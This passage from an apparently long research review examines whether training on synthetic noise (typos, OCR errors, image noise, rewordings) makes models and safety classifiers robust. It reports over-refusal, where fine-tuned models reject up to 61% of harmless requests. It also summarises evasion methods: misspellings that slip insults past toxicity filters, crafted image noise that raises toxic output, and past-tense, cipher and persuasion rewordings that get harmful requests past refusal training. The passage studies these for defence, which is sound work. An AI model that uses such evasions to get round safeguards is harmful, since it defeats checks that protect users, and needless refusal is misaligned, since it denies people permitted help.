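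Programs that generate typos may have a similar limitation. Applying the same adjacent-key errors to different words creates many new examples, but it doesn't add the kinds of errors made by people who spell by sound or write in a second language.

### The errors OCR leaves in text

OCR errors are easy to imitate because each program tends to confuse particular characters. To estimate an error model, researchers line up OCR output with the correct text and count how often each character turns into something else:

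probability that a becomes b = times a became b / times a occurs in the correct text

Suppose the letter "m" occurs 10,000 times in the correct text, with these invented counts:

| OCR output for "m" | Count | Estimated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m | 9,970 | 0.997 |
| rn | 20 | 0.002 |
| n | 10 | 0.001 |

A program can then go through any clean text and replace each "m" according to these probabilities. Multiplying the error probabilities by ten gives heavier noise with the same pattern. A uniform error model would spread the same total error rate of 0.3% evenly over the 25 other letters. It would turn "m" into "q" as often as into "n", 0.012% of the time for each, while the real OCR program produces "n" about eight times as often. If the uniform model only replaced single letters, it would never turn "m" into "rn". Even the estimated table treats each character separately, so it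 can't reproduce damage such as a stain that ruins several neighbouring words.

Guan and colleagues estimated their table from a public collection of OCR errors and used it to corrupt the text of 50 nineteenth-century novels. This gave 894,271 pairs of corrupted and correct passages for training the corrector in step 5 of their system. On restored English pages, the corrector reduced Tesseract's overall error rate from 2.81% to 2.00%. It improved 69% of passages and left 24% the same, but made 7% worse.

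The same corrector made GPT-4o's transcripts worse, raising the error rate from 6.06% to 6.57%. Guan and colleagues explain that GPT-4o tends to replace hard-to-read text with plausible words, which contain no spelling mistakes for the corrector to detect. The corrector was trained on the errors of traditional OCR programs, so GPT-4o's errors were in effect a kind of noise missing from its training.

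Training can also make a system tolerate errors without correcting them first. In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) trained taggers, which label words in a text, for example as names of people or places. They added random insertions, deletions and substitutions to the training text, with all letters equally likely. One method trained on a mixture of clean and noisy sentences, and another also trained the model to give similar outputs for the two versions of a sentence. Both made taggers more accurate on text with OCR errors and human misspellings, while accuracy on clean text stayed about the same. Training on uniform noise therefore helped with errors that had quite different patterns.

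In a follow-up, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021), the same researchers ran an OCR program on a large amount of known text and used its errors to train a model that adds similar errors to clean sentences. Taggers trained on these more realistic errors did better on OCR output than taggers trained with the earlier noise.

*Scrambled Text* (Bourne, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about language models that correct OCR errors in old newspapers. Corrupting characters at different rates worked better than corrupting them all at the same rate, and too little corruption was better than too much. Models trained on the synthetic errors outperformed those trained on real ones.

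These results are the most encouraging for refusal training because a tagger, like a model deciding whether to refuse, has to make the right decision about text that contains errors. But an OCR program repeats the same kinds of mistakes, so a few pages of its output can reveal most of them. People's typing errors vary more, and someone trying to get past a filter can change their errors at will.

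### Realism, variety, amount and real examples

Realism helped only in the parts of an image that the system needed to read. When Pipatanakul replaced the backgrounds and pictures on synthetic pages with plain white, the median error rate changed by at most 1.6 points, in no consistent direction. Using one font instead of many then raised the error rate on handwriting by 7 to 13 points. Realistic page sources did not always help. For a model that reads one block of text at a time, redrawn Thai pages gave a median error rate of 15.6% on print, compared with 5.5% for pages based on English documents. Pipatanakul could not explain this reversal.

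Adding variety had the clearest effect, but it mostly improved accuracy on the kinds of text added. Ye and colleagues added one kind at a time to a set of 500,000 synthetic images. Adding curved text raised accuracy on curved words from 20% to 47%, but on tilted words only from 30% to 33%. Adding tilted text then raised accuracy to 87% on tilted words and 77% on curved words. Tilted text therefore helped much more with curved words than curved text did with tilted words. Developers of typo programs could look for similar asymmetries, because a noise family that improves performance on several others is more useful than one that helps only with itself.

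Adding variety helped more than adding images. Doubling Ye and colleagues' varied set from 5 to 10 million images raised average accuracy on the harder benchmark by only 0.3 points. Baek and colleagues got better results with 110,000 real images from 11 datasets than with 146,000 from seven. However, only the smaller set included images from the four newest datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

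Too much damage can also reduce accuracy. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, cropping and rotating real training images raised CRNN's accuracy from 74.8% to 80.0%. Doing the same to synthetic images lowered it from 75.8% to 73.4%, probably because those images were already distorted. For example, rotating a word that is already tilted 45 degrees by a further 45 degrees leaves it vertical. Typo programs could cause the same problem if they corrupt requests that already contain errors.

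Mixing in real data was the most reliable improvement. Adding 32,000 real images, 1% of the real set, to Ye and colleagues' 5 million synthetic images closed 70% of the remaining gap on general photographs. In *DocDjinn*, real and synthetic data together usually did at least as well as real data alone, although synthetic handwriting made one image-based model worse. For refusal training, this suggests generating most of the noisy examples with a typo program, adding a smaller set of requests that people really misspelled, and holding some of those back for testing.

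## Does invented spelling noise prepare a model for real misspellings?

Invented spelling noise can prepare a model for real misspellings if it includes the mistakes people commonly make, especially missing letters. In one translation experiment, training on invented noise recovered about half of the quality lost to real errors, while an earlier experiment found almost no benefit. Large language models stand to benefit less because they already read most misspellings well. Deliberate misspellings meant to get past a filter are harder to prepare for because they differ from typing slips and keep changing.

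### Two translation experiments that disagree

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. Their main model built each word from its letters, so a typo could not break a word into odd tokens. The synthetic noise included scrambling all the letters of a word and replacing one letter with another from an adjacent key. For natural noise, they took lists of real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history and essays by language learners, and misspelled every word on the lists. This changed about 40% of the French words. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

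| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Scrambled letters and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

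Each model did well on the kind of noise it had trained on and badly on other kinds. Neither kind of synthetic noise alone helped with natural errors, and combining the two added only 1.3 points.

Training on scrambled letters even made keyboard typos harder to translate, likely because the model learned to ignore letter order. Belinkov and Bisk found that, after this training, the parts of the model that process letters gave nearly equal weight to every position. Ignoring order helps with "nosie" but not with "noide", where one letter is wrong. A simpler model that averaged the letters of each word, and so was unaffected by scrambling, scored 34.26 on scrambled French and 4.27 on French with keyboard typos.

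The score of 36.00 for training on natural errors is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test errors came from the same list. In effect, the model was tested on a kind of noise it had already seen. The French list had about 176,000 misspellings, so each would have occurred about 12 times in the training text on average. The German list had only about 3,400, so each would have occurred more than 400 times on average.

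Training on natural errors also cut the score on clean French from 42.54 to 28.77. The training text contained only a few misspellings of each listed word and never the correct spelling, so the model could learn just those misspellings. Training on keyboard typos, which also changed every word but in many more ways, lowered the clean-text score much less. A model trained on a mix of keyboard typos and natural errors scored 38.47 on clean text and 34.66 on natural errors.

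Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got a much better result on the same benchmark in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of the words in the training text unchanged. In each of the others, they deleted a letter, inserted one, replaced one with a random letter or swapped two neighbouring letters, with equal probability. They used natural errors only for testing. The table shows BLEU scores for different amounts of natural noise.

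| Language | Words misspelled in test (%) | Clean training | Noisy training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0 | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| German | 2.4 | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| German | 9.7 | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| German | 39.4 | 12.49 | 23.34 |
| French | 0 | 39.61 | 39.94 |
| French | 53.7 | 11.48 | 19.43 |
| Czech | 0 | 27.48 | 27.09 |
| Czech | 24.5 | 16.64 | 18.91 |

At the heaviest noise level, training on invented errors recovered 50% of the lost quality in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It lowered scores on clean text by at most 0.7 points.

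### What could explain the difference

The choice of edits probably matters most. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise never changed the number of letters in a word. They examined about 40 natural German errors by hand and found that 34% reflected how a word sounds, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". Both examples lack a letter, so random deletion roughly imitates them even though it isn't based on sound.

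Karpukhin and colleagues tested how much each edit contributed, using German text with the heaviest natural noise. The score was 12.49 without training noise and 23.34 with all four edits.

| Edit | Score with only this edit | Score with the other three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletion, the improvement shrank from 10.85 points to 2.47. The absence of deletion from the earlier experiment could therefore explain most of the disagreement in German. Substitution slightly lowered the score when used alone, but leaving it out of the mixture lowered it by 3.11 points, so a developer who tested noise families one at a time would have discarded a useful one.

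The experiments also differed in how much of the text they corrupted. Belinkov and Bisk's keyboard noise changed every word, so the model saw no clean sentences in training, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean. The earlier models trained on one fixed noisy copy of the text, while the later experiment drew new errors on every pass, which makes particular misspellings harder to memorize. The later experiment also used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, instead of an older recurrent network. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

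The two experiments' French results are closer than they seem. On natural errors, the later model scored 19.43 after noisy training, and Belinkov and Bisk's best model trained without natural errors scored 18.71. The later result looks better mainly because its model trained on clean text scored only 11.48, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's scored 17.42. The scores are not directly comparable, because 54% of the words in the later test were misspelled, compared with 41% in the earlier one.

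Evidence from tagging supports the more optimistic result. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler trained taggers on text with random edits, and the taggers also improved on human misspellings. For OCR text, training on imitations of an OCR program's errors helped more than training on random edits.

Invented noise did not help with posts from Reddit, however. In Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment, noisy training lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1. One reason is that the posts contain few misspellings. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, cite an estimate that 2.2% of the words in the English posts are misspelled. In the German test, noisy training had added only 0.22 points at a similar rate of misspelling.

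The posts differ from edited text mainly in their slang, new words, emoticons and abbreviations. One French example is "catho" for "catholique", which no single-letter edit would produce. Noisy refusal training could have the same limitation. If informal requests get past refusal because of their vocabulary or tone, adding typos to the training data will not help.

### Large models that never trained on added noise

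Both translation experiments used small models trained from scratch. Peters and Martins asked whether newer systems still needed noise training. They added errors to between 10% and 100% of the words and estimated how many COMET points each system would lose if every word had an error. COMET uses a model to score a translation by comparing it with the source text and a human reference. The table gives results for English to French.

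| System | Score on clean text | Loss with swapped letters | Loss with missing letters | Loss with adjacent-key typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS (233 million parameters) | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 73.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower (7 billion) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

The four systems performed almost equally well on clean text, but when every word had an error, OPUS's performance fell about nine to sixteen times as much as GPT-3.5's. NLLB and Tower were also far more robust than OPUS, although their developers had used no technique designed to make them so. Model size explains only part of the difference in robustness. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters did about as well as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual model of similar size, did nearly as badly as OPUS.

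The systems ranked similarly on real social media posts, mostly from Twitter, which people had also corrected by hand. From English to German, translating the original post instead of the corrected one lowered estimated translation quality by 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Performance on invented errors was therefore a reasonable guide to performance on real ones, at least for ranking these systems.

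Real misspellings still reduce accuracy in some tasks. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) tested nine models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, in six languages. They fine-tuned each model on clean text, then tested it on sentences with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history in two tasks and simulated keyboard typos in the third. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

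The loss was less than one point for recognizing the purpose of a short command, such as a request to play an album, and about five points for language inference, where the texts were longer and contained about three times as many errors. The command task is closer to recognizing the purpose of a harmful request, so its smaller loss is encouraging. Some of Wikipedia's misspellings are real words in the wrong place, such as German "hörten" ("heard") for "hören" ("hear"), and these can change a sentence's meaning.

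### Noise in instruction tuning

Large models already tolerate misspellings, so adding noise to their later training has little left to improve. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four base models on about 123,000 instruction-response pairs. They varied the share of altered instructions from none to all, using six kinds of alteration. Five deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, and the sixth misspelled a quarter of the words. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

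| Model | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, noisy training | Noisy test, clean training | Noisy test, noisy training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 66.0 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

Noisy training narrowed the gap between clean and noisy tests from 6.7 to 5.8 points for the largest of these models and by 0.3 points for the two smaller ones, whose gains on the noisy test are within the variation between runs. Training could not close the whole gap, because deleting or replacing a word can remove information the model needs. The test used the same six alterations as training, so these modest gains are only for kinds of noise the models had already seen.

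More surprisingly, noisy training sometimes helped on clean instructions. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.0% to 66.2% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise acts as a form of regularization, as in Bishop's analysis, and stops the model from depending on particular phrasings.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the benefit comes from learning to read noisy text. After training with the words of every instruction completely shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well on two reasoning tests as after training on the original instructions. Apparently, the model could often work out the task from the text that came with the instruction. Many harmful requests have no such text, so a model cannot learn what to refuse from them if noise makes them unreadable.

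*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also found that typos in training data did little harm. Qwen2 0.5B's score on question answering rose from 68.0 to about 70.

Alajrami and colleagues also looked at safety, although they had not trained the models to refuse. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B produced less toxic text when all their training instructions were noisy, while Qwen 2.5 72B did better with clean ones. All the safety prompts were correctly spelled, so the result does not show how these models would respond to a misspelled harmful request.

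### Correcting the spelling first

The main alternative to noise training is to correct the spelling before the model reads the text. Belinkov and Bisk tried this by running misspelled text through Google's spell-checker, accepting its first suggestion each time, and giving the result to Google Translate. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Language | Clean text | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
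| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered 18% of the lost quality in French and 32% in German. Karpukhin and colleagues' noisy training recovered more, though with a different system. In Czech, spell-checking made translations worse. Czech words have many possible endings, so the spell-checker often listed many candidates, and the first was not necessarily right.

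Better correctors exist, but some translation systems hardly need them. Peters and Martins trained a neural corrector that raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half of the words had errors, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score on the same text. On the Reddit posts, where misspellings are rare, both this corrector and a simple spell-checker lowered all four systems' scores by about one point or more. The neural corrector improved 29% of Tower's translations and worsened 35%. A corrector therefore helps a model that handles misspellings poorly when the text is full of them, but can harm a model that handles them well when there is little to correct.

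A language model can also correct the text itself. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, using Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. A program searched for the most damaging way to alter each instruction, either by misspelling words or replacing them with similar ones. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy the models lost, averaged over models and tasks.

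| Method | Loss with misspellings | Loss with replaced words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Majority vote over several corrected versions | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Training altered and original instructions to look alike inside the model | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Asking the model to correct the instruction first | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Repeated correction by a model trained for it | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Asking the model to correct the instruction removed about four-fifths of the loss from misspellings, without further training. Training the model to represent altered and original instructions alike, the method closest to noise augmentation, removed less than a third. This training did slightly better than correction on replaced words, where there may be no visible error to correct.

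None of these tasks involved refusal. Still, this kind of correction needs no retraining, only an extra step for each request, so a developer considering noisy refusal training should at least compare the two approaches.

### When people misspell on purpose

Content moderation offers the closest evidence on deliberate misspellings, because people have long used them to get insults past automatic filters. Their methods differ from those in most attack programs. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked how many machine-made misspellings of offensive words people use. Among the existing programs, TextBugger, which is meant to imitate human typos, did best. Of its misspellings of five common insults, 52% had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters. But only 7% of its misspellings of a longer list of words appeared in 34 million comments on news sites. People more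 often repeat letters ("dirrrty"), use digits ("mor0ns") or capitalize part of a word to add a meaning ("democRATs").

Le and colleagues then collected over 600,000 human-written variants by searching 18 million sentences for words with similar sounds and spellings. They used these variants to attack classifiers of toxic comments, trying one after another until the classifier labelled the comment harmless. As a defence, they trained a classifier on human-written misspellings from a separate collection of comments. They also built a classifier that uses only the sounds of words. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one set of toxic comments.

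| Classifier | Human-written misspellings | Human-written and TextBugger misspellings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, ordinary training | 72 | 82 |
| BERT, trained on human-written misspellings | 41 | 72 |
| Sound-based classifier | 14 | 86 |

Training on real misspellings nearly halved the attacker's success rate, even though the attacker's misspellings came from other sources. The benefit mostly disappeared when the attacker could also use TextBugger, so natural noise did not prepare the classifier well for synthetic noise either, at least against an attacker who could try many spellings. The sound-based classifier had the same weakness as Belinkov and Bisk's letter-averaging model: it was almost unaffected by the changes its design ignores, but more vulnerable than ordinary BERT to the combined attack.

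A commercial classifier's response to a misspelling can change over time. In 2017, researchers lowered the toxicity score that Google's Perspective API gave one sentence from 0.84 to 0.20 by changing "idiot" to "idiiot". Ye, Le and Lee (2023) report in *NoisyHate* that the misspelled sentence scored 0.88 by 2022. They also retested three other published attacks, of which two scored above 0.7 and one scored 0.55.

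They then tested the API on 1,339 toxic comments in which they had replaced one important word with a human-written misspelling. It recognized 81% of the clean comments but only 67% of the misspelled ones. The API now largely handled the old machine-made examples but was still vulnerable to misspellings that people use. The test does not show whether noise training produced the improvement. It also included no harmless comments, so it cannot show whether the API had simply become more likely to flag odd spellings.

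Spelling correctors often failed on the same comments. The four that Ye, Le and Lee tested restored the original word in 58% to 76% of cases, ignoring capitalization. Google's corrector was the best overall, but it fixed only 32% of words with special characters, compared with 70% of words with repeated letters. A simple dictionary-based program fixed 81% of words with special characters and 54% of words with repeated letters.

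Developers can make synthetic noise more realistic by studying these tricks first. For *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language experts analyse disguised Korean text from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. The experts turned the patterns they found into rules, including swapping syllables, replacing letters with similar-looking symbols and writing Korean words in the Latin alphabet. A program then applied several rules to each sentence. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for XLM-R, a multilingual classifier.

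| Training text | Ordinary test | Disguised test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Disguised | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on disguised text closed most of the gap and did not reduce performance on ordinary text. The researchers disguised neutral sentences as well as toxic ones, so the classifier could not treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the results do not show how well the classifier would handle a trick the experts had not recorded.

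Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ContiGuard* that a detector trained once on known misspellings will become less effective as new ones appear. For example, a detector that has learned to recognize repeated letters ("iiiddioot") may still miss digits that replace letters ("id10t"). They propose retraining the detector each time a new kind of misspelling appears, using stored examples of earlier kinds so that it doesn't forget them. They also ask a language model what each disguised text might mean and give the detector that interpretation along with the text. Regular retraining would let developers adapt refusal training to new misspellings, but each new trick would work until they noticed it and updated the model.

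## What happens when noise is added to safety training itself?

Safety systems trained on noisy or reworded examples fail much less often on the same kind of noise or rewording, but there is little evidence that the benefit extends to other kinds. No published study appears to have varied the spelling noise in refusal training and then tested the model on kinds of noise left out of training. In the closest controlled test, *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) trained a text classifier on typos and other character changes, which only slightly reduced its errors on a different kind of character change.

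The other direct evidence comes from a probe that detects malicious prompts, models that read images, and requests that researchers reworded without misspelling them. Two methods did better on unfamiliar input without adding noisy examples. One reads the model's activations at a later point, and the other trains the model to reason about a request before answering it.

### Retraining a probe on typos

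To repair the probe whose detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% under light noise, David and colleagues retrained it on messages containing four kinds of error:

- an adjacent-key typo in the last word
- an added or missing full stop at the end
- a stray capital just before a punctuation mark
- a changed final punctuation mark, such as a slash in place of a question mark.

Each kind of noise had a 50% chance of appearing in a message, and every message had at least one. Retraining cut the share of noisy malicious prompts that the probe missed from 14.6% to 6.2%, recovering about 70% of the detection rate lost to noise. The probe got no worse on clean malicious prompts, missing 2.5% of them, but it still missed noisy ones about two and a half times as often.

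The test messages combined the same kinds of error as the training messages, and the only addition was a second typo earlier in the message. Full combinations had appeared in few training messages, because the program chose all four kinds for only one in 15. The result shows that the probe could handle heavier mixtures of familiar errors, but it leaves open how the probe would handle missing letters, split words or digits in place of letters.

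Some errors that the training messages included also remained a problem. Replacing the final full stop with a slash reduced detection to 93.8% by itself, as low as the whole mixture did.

### Reading the model at a later point

A different repair worked better and needed no noisy training data. David and colleagues measured the angle by which a typo rotates a model's activation vectors. At the misspelled token, the rotation averaged 43° to 56°, while the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts differ by about 35°. Ten tokens after the typo, less than 15% of the effect remained.

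The original probe read the last token, which was right next to most of the errors. The researchers therefore appended a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens to each message and trained a new probe to read the end of that text. By then the model has processed the whole request, but the disturbance from the typos has mostly faded. The system then discards the added text, so it does not affect the model's answer.

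This probe caught 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of noisy ones, even though it was trained only on clean messages. Moving the reading point relies on a property shared by many errors, so developers don't have to guess which errors people will make, as they would when retraining on typos. The fading also occurred in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, but the researchers tested the probe only on Llama.

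However, the location of the errors matters. The researchers also used clean text to train probes that read several tokens at once, then tested them under light and heavy noise. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of malicious prompts caught.

| What the probe reads | Light noise near the end | Typo in every second word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
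| Average of the whole message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Whole message, weighted towards relevant tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |

Averaging the whole message almost removed the effect of a few errors in one place, but it was the worst choice when errors were spread throughout. A more complex classifier that still read only the last token did not help, losing 12.5 points under light noise. The researchers reported results for the appended text only under light noise, and its advantage might be smaller in a message full of typos.

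Prompts from unfamiliar sources were a bigger problem than typos. On collections of prompts left out of its training, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts without typos on average, and typos lowered that by 3.5 points. Reading after the appended text raised the typo-free figure to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points. A safety system can therefore become robust to typos on familiar kinds of prompts and still miss most malicious prompts of unfamiliar kinds.

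### Random noise in images

The fullest test of noise in safety training involves vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, built a training set called Robust-VLGuard. It contains 4,467 ordinary instructions to keep the models helpful, 1,000 safety examples in which the image matches the text, and 1,000 safety examples written for text alone, half of them paired with random photographs.

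Training added Gaussian noise to 70% of the images, shifting every pixel by a small random amount. The standard deviation of these shifts varied at random from 0.01 to 0.15, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The test used the same type of noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is within the training range.

The researchers gave each model 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic language, along with a clean or noisy image. They measured safety by the share of responses that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. This tests toxic writing, not refusal of harmful requests. For comparison, they also trained the models on VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, using its developers' method. Helpfulness is the score out of 100 on a test of general image understanding.

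| Model and safety training | Helpfulness, clean | Helpfulness, noisy | Toxic responses, clean (%) | Toxic responses, noisy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2 8B, original | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| InternVL2 8B, VLGuard | 42.9 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| InternVL2 8B, Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B, original | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B, VLGuard | 28.8 | 29.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
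| LLaVA-v1.5 7B, Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, original | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, VLGuard | 17.5 | 17.6 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Robust-VLGuard made all three models much safer on noisy images and reduced their helpfulness on clean ones by at most 3.7 points. But most of the safety improvement appeared on clean images too. InternVL2's toxic responses fell by 22.7 points on noisy images and by 20.6 points on clean ones, so most of the improvement probably came from the safety examples.

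Training on noise could explain only why the gap between clean and noisy images narrowed. The gap shrank from 6.7 to 4.6 points for InternVL2, from 9.3 to 0.5 points for MiniGPT-4, and from 2.4 points to slightly below zero for LLaVA. Even this explanation is uncertain, because the researchers did not train any model on the same examples without noise.

The gap can also narrow because a model becomes less safe with clean images. VLGuard reduced MiniGPT-4's gap from 9.3 to 2.4 points, mainly because the model produced more toxic text with clean images than before.

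The researchers tested stronger random noise only on models without the new training. In four newer models, toxic responses increased at every step as the noise's standard deviation rose to 0.27. InternVL2.5 8B's toxic response rate, for example, rose from 43.9% on clean images to 54.0%. Robust-VLGuard's training noise stopped at 0.15, so it is unknown whether its benefit extends to noise of this strength.

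### Noise designed to cause failures

Random noise and crafted noise can look equally faint to a person. To craft noise, an attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make a toxic response more likely. The models trained on Robust-VLGuard had no earlier exposure to crafted noise. The next table gives the percentage of their responses that were toxic under crafted noise of medium strength.

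| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Crafted noise | Crafted noise after DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2 8B | 29.9 | 34.5 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 16.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

Training on random noise gave little protection against crafted noise. It lowered MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic responses by 27.6 points under random noise, but by only 6 to 7 points under crafted noise, depending on the noise's strength.

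The last column gives the results when the researchers first ran the crafted images through DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to add a little random noise to a picture and then partly remove it. After a small number of steps, the remaining noise was nearly Gaussian. This was close to the noise the trained models had already seen, and they handled these images about as well as clean ones. Stronger crafted noise needed more steps.

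Noise training and DiffPure worked well together for MiniGPT-4. Before noise training, DiffPure reduced the model's rate of toxic responses under crafted noise only to about 45%, roughly the rate under random noise. Noise training mattered less for LLaVA. DiffPure lowered the rate by 19.3 points in the version trained on VLGuard and 18.6 points in the version trained on Robust-VLGuard, bringing each close to its level on clean images. This makes sense because random noise had little effect on LLaVA.

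A similar division of labour might suit text. A simple program could replace look-alike symbols and digits with ordinary letters and remove invisible characters before the model reads a request. The result might still contain mistakes, but they would be closer to ordinary typos, so refusal training would have fewer kinds of noise to cover. Nobody has tested this combination on refusals.

### Adding reworded examples

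Experiments with reworded requests come closer to refusal training, though they change grammar rather than spelling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that models that refuse a direct harmful request often answer it when it is reworded in the past tense. They then tried to fix this by including past-tense requests in training.

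They took 50 harmful requests, made 394 past-tense versions of them, and paired each version with a short refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on past-tense versions of 50 other harmful requests, so it had been trained on this kind of rewording but not on these requests. A request counted as a failure if any of 20 rewordings produced a harmful answer. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

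| Share of refusals in the training data (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

Coverage worked very well for the form it included. From about eight versions of each of only 50 requests, the model learned to refuse unseen requests written in that form. This is encouraging for typos, since developers would not need to misspell every possible harmful request. But the test contained no other new forms, so the experiment does not show whether learning one rewording helps with another.

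Over-refusal grew even though the number of refusals stayed the same. Every version of the model trained on the same 394, and the researchers changed their proportion by varying the number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,000 at 2% refusals to about 900 at 30%. The model rejected 6% of the harmless requests after training on one mixture and 61% after training on another. A developer who adds misspelled harmful requests to a training set would also have to watch the ratio of refusals to ordinary conversations.

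No mixture was clearly best. At 2%, the model still answered a quarter of the harmful requests, and at 5% it refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data would improve this trade-off.

### Training the model to reason first

Adding examples deals with one form of request at a time. The alternative is to teach a model to work out what the user is asking for, so that the form matters less. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a version of this that the company used for its o-series models. Developers teach the model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers.

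Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, compared reasoning with ordinary refusal training on the same 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. They prepared the reasoning examples in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o a harmful request together with guidelines on how to reason about it.
2. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, reflected on it, gave it a safety score from 0 to 1 and used the score to decide on a refusal.
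3. Other models checked the result, and the researchers kept only examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal.
4. They removed the guidelines and trained Llama 3.1 to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone.

The test included plain harmful requests, like those in training, and four forms that neither version had trained on. The figures are percentages of unsafe responses.

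| Form of request | 8B, refusals only | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain (seen) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online (unseen) | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Cipher (unseen) | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense (unseen) | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion (unseen) | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

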